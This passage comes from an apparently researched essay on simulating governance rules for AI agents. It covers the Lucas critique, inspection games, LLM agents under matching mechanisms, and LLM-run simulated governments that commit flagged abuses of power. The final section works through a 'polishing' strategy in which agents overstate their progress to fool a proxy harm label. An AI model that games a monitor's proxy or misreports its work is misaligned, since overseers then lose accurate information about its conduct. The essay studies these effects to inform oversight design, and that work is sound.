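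A trader that could learn would also not choose to bid at random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman found that reinforcement learning could discover more profitable strategies than those in equilibria among a small set of zero-intelligence strategies. More profitable strategies need not change the market's efficiency, since profit-seeking students also reached 99%. But how the simulated traders behave can matter when a researcher compares market designs. In *Agent-Based Model Exploration of Latency Arbitrage in Fragmented Financial Markets*, Duffin and Cartlidge (2019) tested whether periodic call auctions improve efficiency, using traders called ZIP, which adjust their profit margins in response to recent prices. They reached the opposite conclusion to an earlier study that used random traders.

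A narrower but still substantial version of the original claim holds. In a double auction, total gains are high for decision rules as different as a student's and a random number generator's, as long as nobody trades at a loss and there aren't too many unsuitable traders.

### Three further arguments for scripted agents

A rule that makes an action impossible works regardless of the agents' goals. If an operator removes the tool that agents use to transfer money, transfers through it fall to zero for scripted, RL and LLM agents. For that outcome, the second bracket of the decomposition is zero, and the invariance assumption isn't needed. This holds only if the block catches every form of the action and the outcome of interest is the action itself. If the operator cares about collusion, and transfers are only one way to arrange it, agents may find another. A block can also have side effects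 without any adaptation. The price ceiling, for example, stopped buyers with high values from outbidding the rest.

Another argument starts from the agents' incentives. Economists call a mechanism strategy-proof if honesty is always at least as good for an agent as any lie. Write Pᵢ for agent i's true ranking of the possible outcomes, P′ᵢ for any false ranking, P₋ᵢ for whatever the other agents report, and φᵢ for what the mechanism then gives agent i. The condition is

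φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) ≽ᵢ φᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ)

for every false ranking and every set of reports by the others, where ≽ᵢ means "is at least as good for i as". A script that reports honestly is then a best response, and an agent that starts out honest has nothing to gain by changing. But the guarantee covers only lies about one's own ranking. It does not cover bribes or agreements between agents. It also leaves room for lies that cost nothing, and an agent that learns from its payoffs has no reason to give those up. And the agent has to recognise that honesty is best, which is not certain for language models that miss the best action in a two-action game.

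The last argument is that simple agents make a researcher's mistakes easier to find. Gode and Sunder point out that a program meant to imitate real traders needs many ad hoc assumptions, and that its complexity would make it hard to see how the rules affect the outcome. With one-line traders, they could confirm a surprising simulation result by deriving the same pattern mathematically. Cliff and Bruten could likewise use probability theory to work out where the model would go wrong. The harm-charge sweep in SWARM could be checked in a similar way. However, someone has to do these checks, and an assumption that everyone can see may still be false.

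### Matching mechanisms with LLM agents

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested the argument from incentives directly in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* Five LLM agents sought places with five others, for example as job seekers and companies. In some markets the agents negotiated freely, while in others each seeker submitted a ranking and one of five standard mechanisms made the matches. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 100 trials for every combination of market type, preferences, scenario and model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash). Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes lying as easy as possible.

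The mechanisms differ in whether seekers can gain by lying about their preferences. Under deferred acceptance, seekers apply in the order of their lists, and each company provisionally holds the best applicant so far. Because no match is final until the end, a seeker loses nothing by applying to its favourite first. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final at once. A seeker rejected by its first choice may find its second choice already full, so it can do better by listing a safer option first. Random serial dictatorship puts seekers in a random order and gives each its best remaining choice. In top trading cycles, each company's ranking gives certain seekers a claim to it, and the seekers swap claims. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance improves matches for seekers by setting aside some applications that block other seekers without helping the applicant, but it is not fully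 strategy-proof.

| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for seekers | Honest reports by LLM agents | Honest reports by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | lowest of the five | widespread misreporting |

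The first two rows use the same preferences and instructions as an experiment with people. The human figures in the other rows come from studies with different instructions and are only a rough guide.

This experiment tested the effect of changing a rule, and a simulation with honest scripted agents would have predicted much of that effect. If every seeker had been honest, deferred acceptance would always have produced a stable match, in which no seeker and company both prefer each other to the matches they got. With LLM agents, deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When a central program instead paired the agents at random to negotiate, they reached a stable match in at most 60% of trials in any setting. When seekers chose whom to approach, negotiation usually produced stable matches less often than deferred acceptance, but it did so in 99%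 or 100% of trials in three settings.

The prediction failed for top trading cycles. When seekers are honest, this mechanism always produces an efficient match, meaning that no other match would make one seeker better off without making another worse off. But in some job-market settings the agents reached an efficient match less than half the time. Gemini agents were generally less honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where lying can benefit a seeker. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the agents misunderstood a complicated procedure or overthought it. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to none. Honesty also varied with the scenario, averaging 58% across all the mechanisms when the prompt described a job market and 62% when it described school admissions, although the incentives were identical.

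Under the Boston mechanism many agents lied, and those who did often got a better match. The agents' behaviour changed with the rule, broadly as theory predicts. Scripted agents that always told the truth would have approximated this behaviour fairly well under deferred acceptance but poorly under Boston. A mechanism's incentives can therefore indicate in advance where a script is likely to fail.

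Two features of the experiment limit how far this result extends. Under the mechanisms, each agent made a single decision, so the results don't show what agents would do after seeing the outcomes of their reports. Some agents also named the mechanism and its best strategy without being told either. They had evidently learned about it from their training data, which would not help them with a rule that nobody has written about.

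### Classic models rerun with language models

In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took ten well-known models with scripted agents and had a language model make the agents' decisions instead. One was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Others covered rumours, markets and the prisoner's dilemma. The language model received the same kind of observations as the script and chose from the same actions. Zhang and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the average of ten scripted runs.

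The scripted runs themselves averaged 0.911, because chance makes them differ from one another. GPT-4o averaged 0.898, DeepSeek-V3 0.900 and Qwen3-235B 0.885, and each model ran three times on each task. When the researchers gave agents in Schelling's model a richer description, including the cost of moving, the population still became fully segregated but took 18 steps instead of 12.

This experiment reproduced known patterns. It changed the agents but not the rules, so it did not test whether an intervention would have the same effect on both kinds of agent. The fixed list of actions also ruled out any strategy the original modeller had not thought of. The widest gap was in the prisoner's dilemma, the classic case of a conflict between individual payoffs and the common good. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the deterministic scripts in that model, which make any deviation count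 in full. That may be right, but most governance rules also deal with agents responding to payoffs, so the high average is less reassuring than it seems.

A second experiment by the same team shows how much the decision rule can matter. They built a model of Chicago with 19,235 simulated households, randomly displaced 15% of them, and checked whether segregation returned to its level in the 2010 census. They measured segregation with the dissimilarity index, which is 0 when two groups are spread evenly across the city and 1 when they are completely separate. The displacement lowered the index for Black and White residents from 0.835 to 0.716.

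After 15 steps, households run by a language model had brought segregation back to 0.782. Scripted households on the same map, with the same limits on moving, ended anywhere from about 0.05, when they moved at random, to 0.875, when each group had its own threshold for moving. Random behaviour was a very poor substitute for the language model here. The double auction's rules block bad trades and allow good ones, whereas the limits in the Chicago model restrict how many households move but leave the direction largely to the households. The limits still mattered, because segregation overshot the census level when the researchers removed them in part of the city. As with the ten classic models, the aim was to reproduce an existing pattern, and none of these runs tested a housing policy against what happened when a city adopted it.

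### Simulated governments

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) make the boldest recent claim for this view in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*. They conclude that the structure of government affects the outcome more than the choice of model does, except where models fail almost every time. They had LLM agents play the institutions of a government, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three templates that distribute authority differently. The templates are labelled "communist", "socialist" and "US federal", but they are stylised and do not represent real countries. A separate language model read the transcripts and flagged abuses of power. One sufficiently serious passage was enough to count the whole run as a governance failure.

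| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table gives the share of runs with a governance failure. The results for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the claim that rules matter more than agents. Changing the template moves the failure rate by up to 57.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the two models never differ by more than 47.5 points under the same template. The table as a whole doesn't fit the claim. When the two models that failed in every run are excluded, average failure rates vary more across the remaining four models (43% to 97%) than across the three templates (52.5% to about 84%).

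The ranking of the templates also differed between models. GPT-5 mini failed more often under the communist template than the federal one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. With only 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and template, this could be chance. Claude's rates of 40% and 80%, for example, are four and eight runs out of ten. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a ranking of institutions from one model will hold for another.

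The study compared whole systems of government and did not isolate the effect of any single rule. The templates differed in their number of agents (21, 23 and 28), roles and economies, as well as in how they distributed authority. The software can also switch off private messages or transfers, which would have allowed a direct test of a rule that makes an action impossible, but the paper's table of those comparisons marks every score as not reported. Vedanta and Kumaraguru also warn that the filter used to block these actions looks for patterns in the agents' text and could miss a badly formatted message.

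### Where the view is strongest

The case for scripted agents is strongest when rules set hard limits on what agents can do, such as capping the size of a transaction, removing a tool or expelling an agent that cannot return under a new name. If agents have no easy substitute for the restricted action, a scripted simulation can show how the limit affects that action and often whether it also stops useful activity. It can also give a good estimate of total gains in a market whose rules filter out bad trades, such as a double auction.

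An honest script is a reasonable stand-in for LLM agents under simple strategy-proof mechanisms, such as random serial dictatorship or deferred acceptance. Testing the actual model is still worthwhile, because a complicated procedure or a change of wording can make agents honest less often. Taxes, fines and audits that leave every action available don't belong to this class, since they work mainly by giving agents a reason to act differently.

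## The view that a new rule changes the behaviour it was tested on

Macroeconomists argued about this problem long before anyone simulated AI agents. By the early 1970s they were using large statistical models to forecast the economy and to predict what would happen if a government changed a tax or tolerated more inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that the models could forecast well and still give no useful information about a policy change. The data recorded habits that people had formed under the old policy, and a new policy could give them reason to change those habits. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

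### Lucas's argument, premise by premise

The models that Lucas criticised had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government controls (such as tax rates), and ε is a random shock. The function F contains a list of fixed numbers, θ, which economists estimate from past data. One of them might be the share of any extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist put new values of x into the equation, left F and θ alone, and computed the result. Lucas's case against this has three premises:

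1. F and θ summarise people's decision rules, such as how much a household spends or when a firm buys a machine.
2. People choose those rules to suit their circumstances, including the incomes, prices and taxes that they expect in future.
3. A new policy changes those circumstances.

θ will therefore change with the policy, so a value of θ measured under the old policy does not describe behaviour under the new one. Measuring θ more accurately would not help, because Lucas's objection is about the difference between s₀ and s₁, which remains however well a model captures s₀.

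One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds firms part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms treat any change in tax as permanent. But governments often meant the credit to be temporary, and a temporary credit gives a firm an extra reason to buy now what it would otherwise have bought later. Lucas imagined a credit that switches on and off at random and calculated how much more it raises the stock of equipment firms want, when it comes on, than the standard method predicts:

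ratio = [1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

The cost of capital r is 14% a year, and equipment loses δ = 15% of its value a year. If the credit is off this year, q is the chance that it comes on next year. If it is on, p is the chance that it stays on. When the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0), the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5. When it comes on often but never lasts more than a year, the ratio approaches 7. Lucas notes that he assumed firms adjust fully within a year and that slower adjustment would probably lower the ratio somewhat, but the error would still be too large to treat as a minor correction.

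Lucas proposed evaluating policies by treating θ as a function of the rule that the government follows and estimating that function. This works only if people know the rule, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell what they are responding to. Policy-makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore take them "into their confidence". This is in tension with the advice from Reid and colleagues to hide the trigger conditions of circuit breakers. Secrecy may prevent gaming, but agents will still guess at the trigger conditions, and the operator will find it harder to predict what they do.

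### Scripts that nobody measured

The critique applies more strongly to scripted agents than to the models Lucas had in mind, because econometricians estimated s₀ from data, while people who write scripted simulations usually choose it. SWARM, for example, uses a chosen value for how much progress an honest agent makes on a task.

The old economic models also let people respond to prices, which many scripts do not. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* distinguishes two kinds of response. In the simpler kind, a person's action is a(p, ω), where p is the policy and ω is the person's view of how the world works. For example, a fuel tax raises the price of fuel, and drivers buy less by the same rule as before. In the other kind, the action is a(p, ω(p)), because the policy also changes how people see the world. Drivers might take the tax as a sign of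 hard times and save more, become more concerned about the environment, or join a spreading boycott of the government. Each of these would reduce fuel use further.

Lucas was concerned with the second case, specifically with expectations. SWARM's scripts did not factor in the harm charge, so they lacked even the simpler response. A programmer could add that response, for instance by making agents do less of whatever is taxed. But someone would have to estimate or guess how strong it should be, and the critique would still apply to that figure.

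Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADAGE* that fixed behavioural rules expose agent-based models to the Lucas critique. They mention a pioneering model of the housing market in which the agents' behaviour had to be redefined after regulations changed. Modellers can make that change once they know how people respond, but they run the simulation to predict those responses. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), in *ABIDES-Economist*, cite Lucas as a reason to let every agent in a simulated economy learn, including the government and the central bank.

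### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Including the government matters because whoever enforces a rule may respond too. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with deciding whether to speed. The probability of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out, but the police patrol more when more drivers speed. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint, for the mistake of treating an opponent as if it were nature. A driver makes this mistake by thinking of police patrols in the same way as rain.

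The inspection game shows what people can miss because of the fallacy. An agent chooses whether to violate a rule, and an operator chooses whether to audit. The agent gains 2 from a violation but pays a fine of 10 if it is caught. An audit costs the operator 1, and the operator gains 5 if it catches a violator. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the operator's second.

| | Audit | No audit |
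|---|---|---|
| Violate | −8, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the operator always audits, the agent complies. The audits then catch nobody, so the operator stops, and the agent starts violating again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random, each with a frequency that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the operator audits with probability c, a violation earns the agent 2 − 10c on average, which is zero when c = 0.2. If the agent violates with probability v, an audit earns the operator 5v − 1, which is zero when v = 0.2. In general,

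audit rate = gain from violating / fine

violation rate = cost of an audit / benefit of catching a violator

If the fine doubles to 20, the audit rate halves to 0.1, but the violation rate stays at 0.2 because the fine does not appear in its formula. Tsebelis explains that a higher fine deters violations at first, but the enforcers then notice that they are catching fewer people and cut back, and violations return to their old level. A reward for compliance has the same effect. Reducing violations requires changing the operator's payoffs. Halving the cost of an audit, for example, would lower the violation rate to 0.1. Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to regulated industries and concludes that larger fines do not change firms' behaviour in equilibrium.

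### Whether the regulator adapts too

The result depends on the operator being free to change the audit rate. Suppose instead that the rate is fixed in advance at 15%. With a fine of 10, the expected fine for a violation is 1.5, which is less than the gain of 2, so every agent violates. With a fine of 20, the expected fine is 3 and no agent violates.

| Who adapts | Violations as the fine doubles | Audits as the fine doubles |
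|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a script violates 20% of the time) | 20% → 20% | 15% → 15% |
| Agents only | 100% → 0% | 15% → 15% |
| Agents and operator | 20% → 20% | 20% → 10% |

A scripted simulation and the full equilibrium both predict no change in violations, but the agreement is a coincidence. Nothing in the script responds to the fine, whereas in the equilibrium the agents' and operator's responses cancel out. The scripted simulation would also fail to predict that audits halve, which might be what an operator with a tight budget most wants to know.

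Violations drop from 100% to 0% because all the agents in the example are identical. If their gains from a violation were spread evenly between 0 and 4, violations would fall from 62.5% to 25%. With identical agents, doubling the fine changes what they do only if the fixed audit rate is between 10% and 20%. Below 10%, violating is profitable under either fine, and above 20% it is unprofitable under both.

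The row that applies depends on how the operator runs its audits. The middle row covers an audit rate that is written into a platform's code and left alone. An operator who reviews the rate every few months and cuts audits that find nothing is adapting, even if the software itself does not adapt.

Tsebelis thought that his result would hold even if the police moved first. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, everyone would obey the law and the police would then want to patrol less. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, conclude instead that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. They seem to be right, because Tsebelis lets the police revise their decision, which a real first move would rule out. In the example, an operator who committed to auditing slightly more than 20% of jobs would deter every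 violation, even at the lower fine. That commitment would be hard to keep once every audit costs 1 and finds nothing, though an automatic audit may make it more credible than a human inspector would.

Even when both sides choose at the same time, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen find that the result holds only for a discrete set of choices and for small enough changes in payoffs. If the fine fell from 10 to 1.5, for example, it would be smaller than the gain of 2, and agents would break the rule at any audit rate. The result also does not cover agents that can choose how far to cut corners, rather than only whether to. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), an exchange with Tsebelis, William Bianco objected that the game should be repeated rather than played once. His objection is fair for AI agents on a platform, which may meet the same auditor thousands of times.

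Experiments with people give Tsebelis partial support. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played a version of the inspection game in which they could steal money from one another. Each potential thief had an inspector, and participants kept their roles for 30 rounds. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the rest. An inspection cost 5 points, and catching a thief paid 10. In equilibrium, half the participants should steal at either level of punishment, while inspections should fall from 83% to 20% when the punishment rises.

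Inspections fell when punishment was higher, as Tsebelis would expect, but by less than the equilibrium requires. Theft also fell, which his result rules out. Half the sessions began with the low punishment and half with the high one, so the order of the rounds can't explain the difference. Rauhut and Junker argue that punishment deters people because they are not fully rational, since perfectly strategic inspectors would have cut inspections until the deterrent effect disappeared. In a simulation of AI agents, then, both sides' responses matter, and neither an unresponsive script nor a perfect equilibrium reliably predicts how large they will be.

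Evidence from actual law enforcement is less informative. Tsebelis cites a review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime, and he takes this as indirect support. But we would also expect an unclear effect if offenders rarely knew the penalties, or if legislators raised penalties when crime was rising.

Lucas's critique also applies to his own method of policy evaluation, as Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed in work that Grossman describes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. To address this, Grossman proposes modelling policy-makers' choices as well, because doing so can improve forecasts.

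### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

Goodhart's law is easily confused with the Lucas critique. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Lucas's argument is about how people decide, while Goodhart's law is about the link between an indicator and what it is supposed to indicate. An audit that observes violations directly can change behaviour without making the measure less accurate, because the count of violations correctly falls when agents stop committing them. SWARM's harm charge, however, depends on the proxy label. An adaptive agent could respond to the charge by doing better work or by improving only the signals behind the label, and measured toxicity would fall in both cases.

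The risk described by Goodhart's law therefore remains even when the simulated agents adapt. If they learn to evade the charge, the charge will still appear to work if the simulation scores them with the same proxy label that the charge uses. The researcher needs a separate record of whether each interaction was harmful, which is easy to keep in a simulation because the program can define which interactions are harmful.

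Performative prediction is a more recent and more mathematical idea. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for cases in which using a predictive model changes the data that the model is supposed to predict. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the error on a data point z. The model's performance after deployment is then

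PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here the model's parameters, θ, affect both the loss and the data distribution, whereas ordinary machine learning holds the distribution fixed. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it would leave it unchanged.

Suppose that an operator predicts the share of bad jobs and audits in proportion to the prediction. With no audits, 30% of jobs are bad, and each percentage point predicted leads to enough auditing to cut the true share by half a point. A prediction of 30% therefore reduces the true share to 15%. After retraining on that figure, the model predicts 15%, audits fall, and the share rises to 22.5%. The next values are 18.75% and 20.6%, and the process settles at 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome, because each error is half the size of the one before. If each predicted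 point deterred more than one point of bad jobs, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also show that a stable model need not be the one with the lowest error after deployment.

In the Lucas critique, a government changes its policy and the economist needs a theory of how people will respond. In performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues treat the deployed model itself as the cause, and D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying it, can describe any response, whatever the reason for it. But somebody who doesn't know D(θ) may have to deploy the model to find out, which is little help before a rule's first use.

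A published forecast can have the same effect even when no decision automatically follows from it. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* contrasts weather forecasts, which do not measurably affect the weather, with epidemic forecasts, where people's response is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict. This matters for a simulation of governance rules if the deployed agents or their developers can read the results.

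### Doubts about the size and speed of the effect

Some economists accepted Lucas's logic but doubted that it mattered much in practice. Keynesians who looked for shifts in behaviour after policy changes generally concluded that the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. But failing to find a shift is weak evidence. In 2001 Jesper Lindé applied a standard statistical test to data from a simulated economy built so that the critique held, and found that the test often failed to detect it in samples of realistic length.

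The size of the effect also depends on the rule. In the inspection game with audits fixed at 15%, raising the fine from 10 to 13 changes nothing, but raising it from 13 to 14 stops every violation because the expected fine now exceeds the gain of 2 from a violation. If gains varied between agents, violations would fall more gradually. Either way, a researcher can't infer from several adjustments that had little effect that the next one will be harmless.

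Another objection is that a scripted simulation could be roughly right for a while if agents adapt slowly. Lucas himself thought that adaptation would usually be slow, but he replied that some policies change behaviour at once. For example, when people know that a tax surcharge is temporary, they immediately start to spend a larger share of their remaining income. He also replied that slow effects still matter when they arrive, even though forecasters who look only a few months ahead leave them out. AI agents could adapt very slowly or very quickly. An RL agent whose developer has stopped training it will not learn from a new fine until training resumes, whereas an LLM agent may respond as soon as the rule appears in its prompt.

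A more fundamental objection is that Lucas assumed optimal decision rules, while real agents often choose badly, as the language models did when they missed the best action in simple games. This only partly weakens the critique, which requires behaviour to change with the rule but not necessarily in the agent's best interest. The participants in Rauhut and Junker's experiment departed from the equilibrium and still stole less when punishment rose. Poor optimisation does make the response harder to calculate, so a researcher can't repair a scripted simulation merely by assuming that every agent will find its best response.

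### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a rare test of models with and without a behavioural response, because many teams published forecasts that others could later check, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected them. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) analysed 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, made between April 2020 and March 2021 for up to 20 weeks ahead. On average, accuracy worsened by 8% for each extra week ahead.

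They then built a deliberately simple model, SEIRb, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed. Its rate of transmission falls when people feel at risk:

β = β₀ · w / (1 + αf′)^γ

Here β₀ is the basic rate, w is the effect of the weather, and f′ is the perceived risk of death, which follows the actual death rate with a delay. The numbers α and γ set how strongly people and governments respond. If αf′ and γ are both 1, for example, transmission is half what it would be with no perceived risk. Rising deaths lead to caution, which brings deaths down. Caution then fades, and another wave can begin.

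Rahmandad and colleagues compared SEIRb's forecasts with actual deaths 46,116 times, using 46 forecast dates and 53 states and territories. SEIRb did better than the median of all the forecasts, a benchmark that few single models beat. It ranked in the top ten for short forecasts and second for those more than five weeks ahead. When they removed only the behavioural response, the model did much worse than the median and worse than most of the CDC's individual models. Removing the effect of weather, or the step that resets the model to the latest data, worsened the forecasts less.

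A forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level also beat many of the 61 models. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to the same feedback, which pushes the number of people each infected person infects towards about one. Few forecasters had included this feedback. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* likewise found only one model of COVID-19 deaths that explicitly assumed policy would change as the epidemic got worse.

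A comparison of international forecasts supports the same conclusion. In the preprint of *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, models released in July 2020 had a median error of 24.6% at twelve weeks, compared with 98.8% for the model from Imperial College London. The published version notes that the Imperial model and many others based on transmission tended to overestimate mortality, and suggests that people and governments had reacted to worsening conditions. This is weaker evidence than removing one feature from SEIRb, because the models differed in many other ways.

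The SEIRb model was built after the events, and the paper acknowledges that hindsight may have helped. The epidemics in different states were also connected, so the thousands of comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests.

The most important detail for scripted agents is that SEIRb's behavioural response is itself a fixed rule. Within each forecast, people become more careful as deaths rise according to a formula that does not change, although the researchers re-estimated its parameters for every state and date. The comparison therefore supports writing a response into the script, and a one-line response was enough to improve the forecasts greatly. It does not test Lucas's claim that a new policy will change the response itself. Mass vaccination might have tested this by making people less cautious at a given level of deaths, but Rahmandad and colleagues ended their study before vaccines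 and new variants had much effect on the epidemic.

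## What happens when agents see their payoffs and switch strategies

The epidemic model's forecasts improved because its simulated population reacted to deaths. Agents on a platform may instead react to their own payoffs, moving towards the strategies that have earned the most. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have each written rules for this kind of switching that are simple enough to apply by hand.

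### Careful and careless work under SWARM's payoffs

The Baseline scenario that Aiersilan and Savitt used has a gain of 2, a loss of 1, a harm of 2 and an equal split of the surplus. Suppose that the initiator decides how to do the work and that the harm charge ρ is the only rule in force. Careful work has a 0.9 probability of being beneficial and costs the initiator 0.6. Careless work has a probability of 0.6 and costs nothing. (These figures are invented, and 0.9 is slightly above the 0.88 that SWARM's own formula can reach, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) The initiator then earns

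careful: 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) − 0.6 − ρ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 − 0.2ρ

careless: 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1) − ρ × 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 − 0.8ρ

Careless work pays better when there is no charge, and careful work pays better once ρ is above 0.25. If every agent always played its best response, the whole population would switch at that point, but the change is less abrupt in the usual models of switching.

### Three switching rules

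Hommes and Brock (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, studied agents that choose from a fixed list of forecasting methods according to how well each has performed. Brock, Dindo and Hommes (2006), in *Adaptive rational equilibrium with forward looking agents*, restate the rule. The share of agents using strategy i is

nᵢ = e^(βUᵢ) / Σₕ e^(βUₕ)

Here Uᵢ is what strategy i recently earned after costs, and the sum runs over all available strategies. The intensity of choice, β, sets how strongly agents favour strategies that earned more. At β = 0 they ignore payoffs and divide equally among the strategies, and as β grows without limit they all choose the best one. Economists call this a logit rule.

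The table applies it with β = 10. At every charge, the scripted population keeps the mix that the switching population has at ρ = 0, with 18% of agents doing careful work. Earnings are the initiator's average per interaction.

| Harm charge ρ | Careful share when agents switch | Toxicity, switching | Toxicity, scripted | Earnings, switching | Earnings, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
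| 0.5 | 82% | 0.155 | 0.345 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.103 | 0.345 | 0.05 | −0.32 |

The scripted columns show a smaller version of SWARM's harm-charge sweep. When agents switch strategies, a harm charge of 1 cuts toxicity by more than two thirds, and earnings stay just above zero.

Biologists use a different rule, the replicator dynamics, which began as a model of natural selection but also describes agents that copy their more successful neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives it from a simple step:

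p′ = p × W / W̄

Under the replicator rule, a strategy's share in the next round, p′, is its present share p multiplied by its success W and divided by the population's average success W̄. If ρ is 0.5, careful work earns 0.15 and careless work earns 0. Adding these earnings to a baseline of 1 gives careful agents a success of 1.15 and careless agents a success of 1. If 18% of agents are careful, the average success is 1.027, and the careful share grows to 0.18 × 1.15 / 1.027, or about 20%. Over many rounds it approaches 100%, whereas under the logit rule some agents always keep making the worse choice. The replicator rule also can't introduce a strategy that nobody uses, because that strategy's share is zero and stays zero whatever its success.

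Q-learning is a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate, Q, of what each action is worth. Hussain and Belardinelli (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, use this version:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × latest reward

probability of action i = e^(Qᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Qⱼ/T)

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest reward, and the exploration rate T determines how often the agent tries actions that look worse. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent estimates the reward at 0.4 for careless work and 0.25 for careful work when an operator introduces a charge of 0.5. The estimate for careless work then falls to 0.36, then 0.324, and continues towards zero, while the estimate for careful work falls towards 0.15. Careful work has the higher estimate after each has been updated seven times.

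The three rules are closely related. The second line of the Q-learning rule is the logit rule with β = 1/T, so an exploration rate of 0.1 again leads to 82% careful work. Hussain and Belardinelli explain that, if the steps are small, Q-learning approximates the replicator dynamics plus a term for exploration. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) traces this link to Börgers and Sarin, who proved a similar result for a simpler learning rule. RL agents that plan ahead or use neural networks are more complicated, but they also tend to repeat actions that have earned high payoffs.

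### How an LLM agent differs

An LLM agent that reads its payoff history has no fixed update rule. Its next action depends on how the model interprets the text it is given, so there is no α or β to look up. A researcher could estimate a β from the agent's choices, but the estimate might hold only for that model, prompt and range of charges. If the prompt announces the charge and states the payoffs, the agent can work out at once that careful work now has the higher payoff, which a Q-learner has to learn from experience. But the agent may also miss the better option, as the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested often did.

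Behaviour can depend on how payoffs are described as well as on the payoffs themselves, as it did in the matching experiment by Hoshino and colleagues. None of the three formulas has a term for the description, so each would predict the same behaviour whatever the wording.

Memory is another difference, because the agent sees only the part of its history that fits in its prompt or that its memory system retrieves. In the audit example from the first section, a careful job earns 3 points, and a shortcut earns 5 but brings a 12-point fine a quarter of the time. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on every job and judges by the average in its visible record. If the record covers five jobs, there is a 24% chance that it contains no fine, and shortcuts then appear to earn the full 5 points. With 20 jobs, there is still a 23% chance that shortcuts look better than careful work, because avoiding a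 few fines by chance is enough to hide the one-point difference in average earnings. The chance falls to 2% only at about 100 jobs. Two copies of the same model could therefore respond differently to the same audit because one happened to be fined less often.

### A strategy that improves only the label

The worked example has so far assumed that the proxy label is accurate. Now add a third strategy, which can be called polishing. The agent does careless work but spends 0.2 on making the signals look good, for example by overstating its progress. The label rises to 0.9 while the true probability of benefit stays at 0.6. SWARM calculates both the surplus and the charge from the label, so polishing earns

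0.85 − 0.2 − 0.2ρ = 0.65 − 0.2ρ

This is 0.4 more than careful work at every charge, and it beats careless work even when ρ is zero. The logit rule with β = 10 gives these results:

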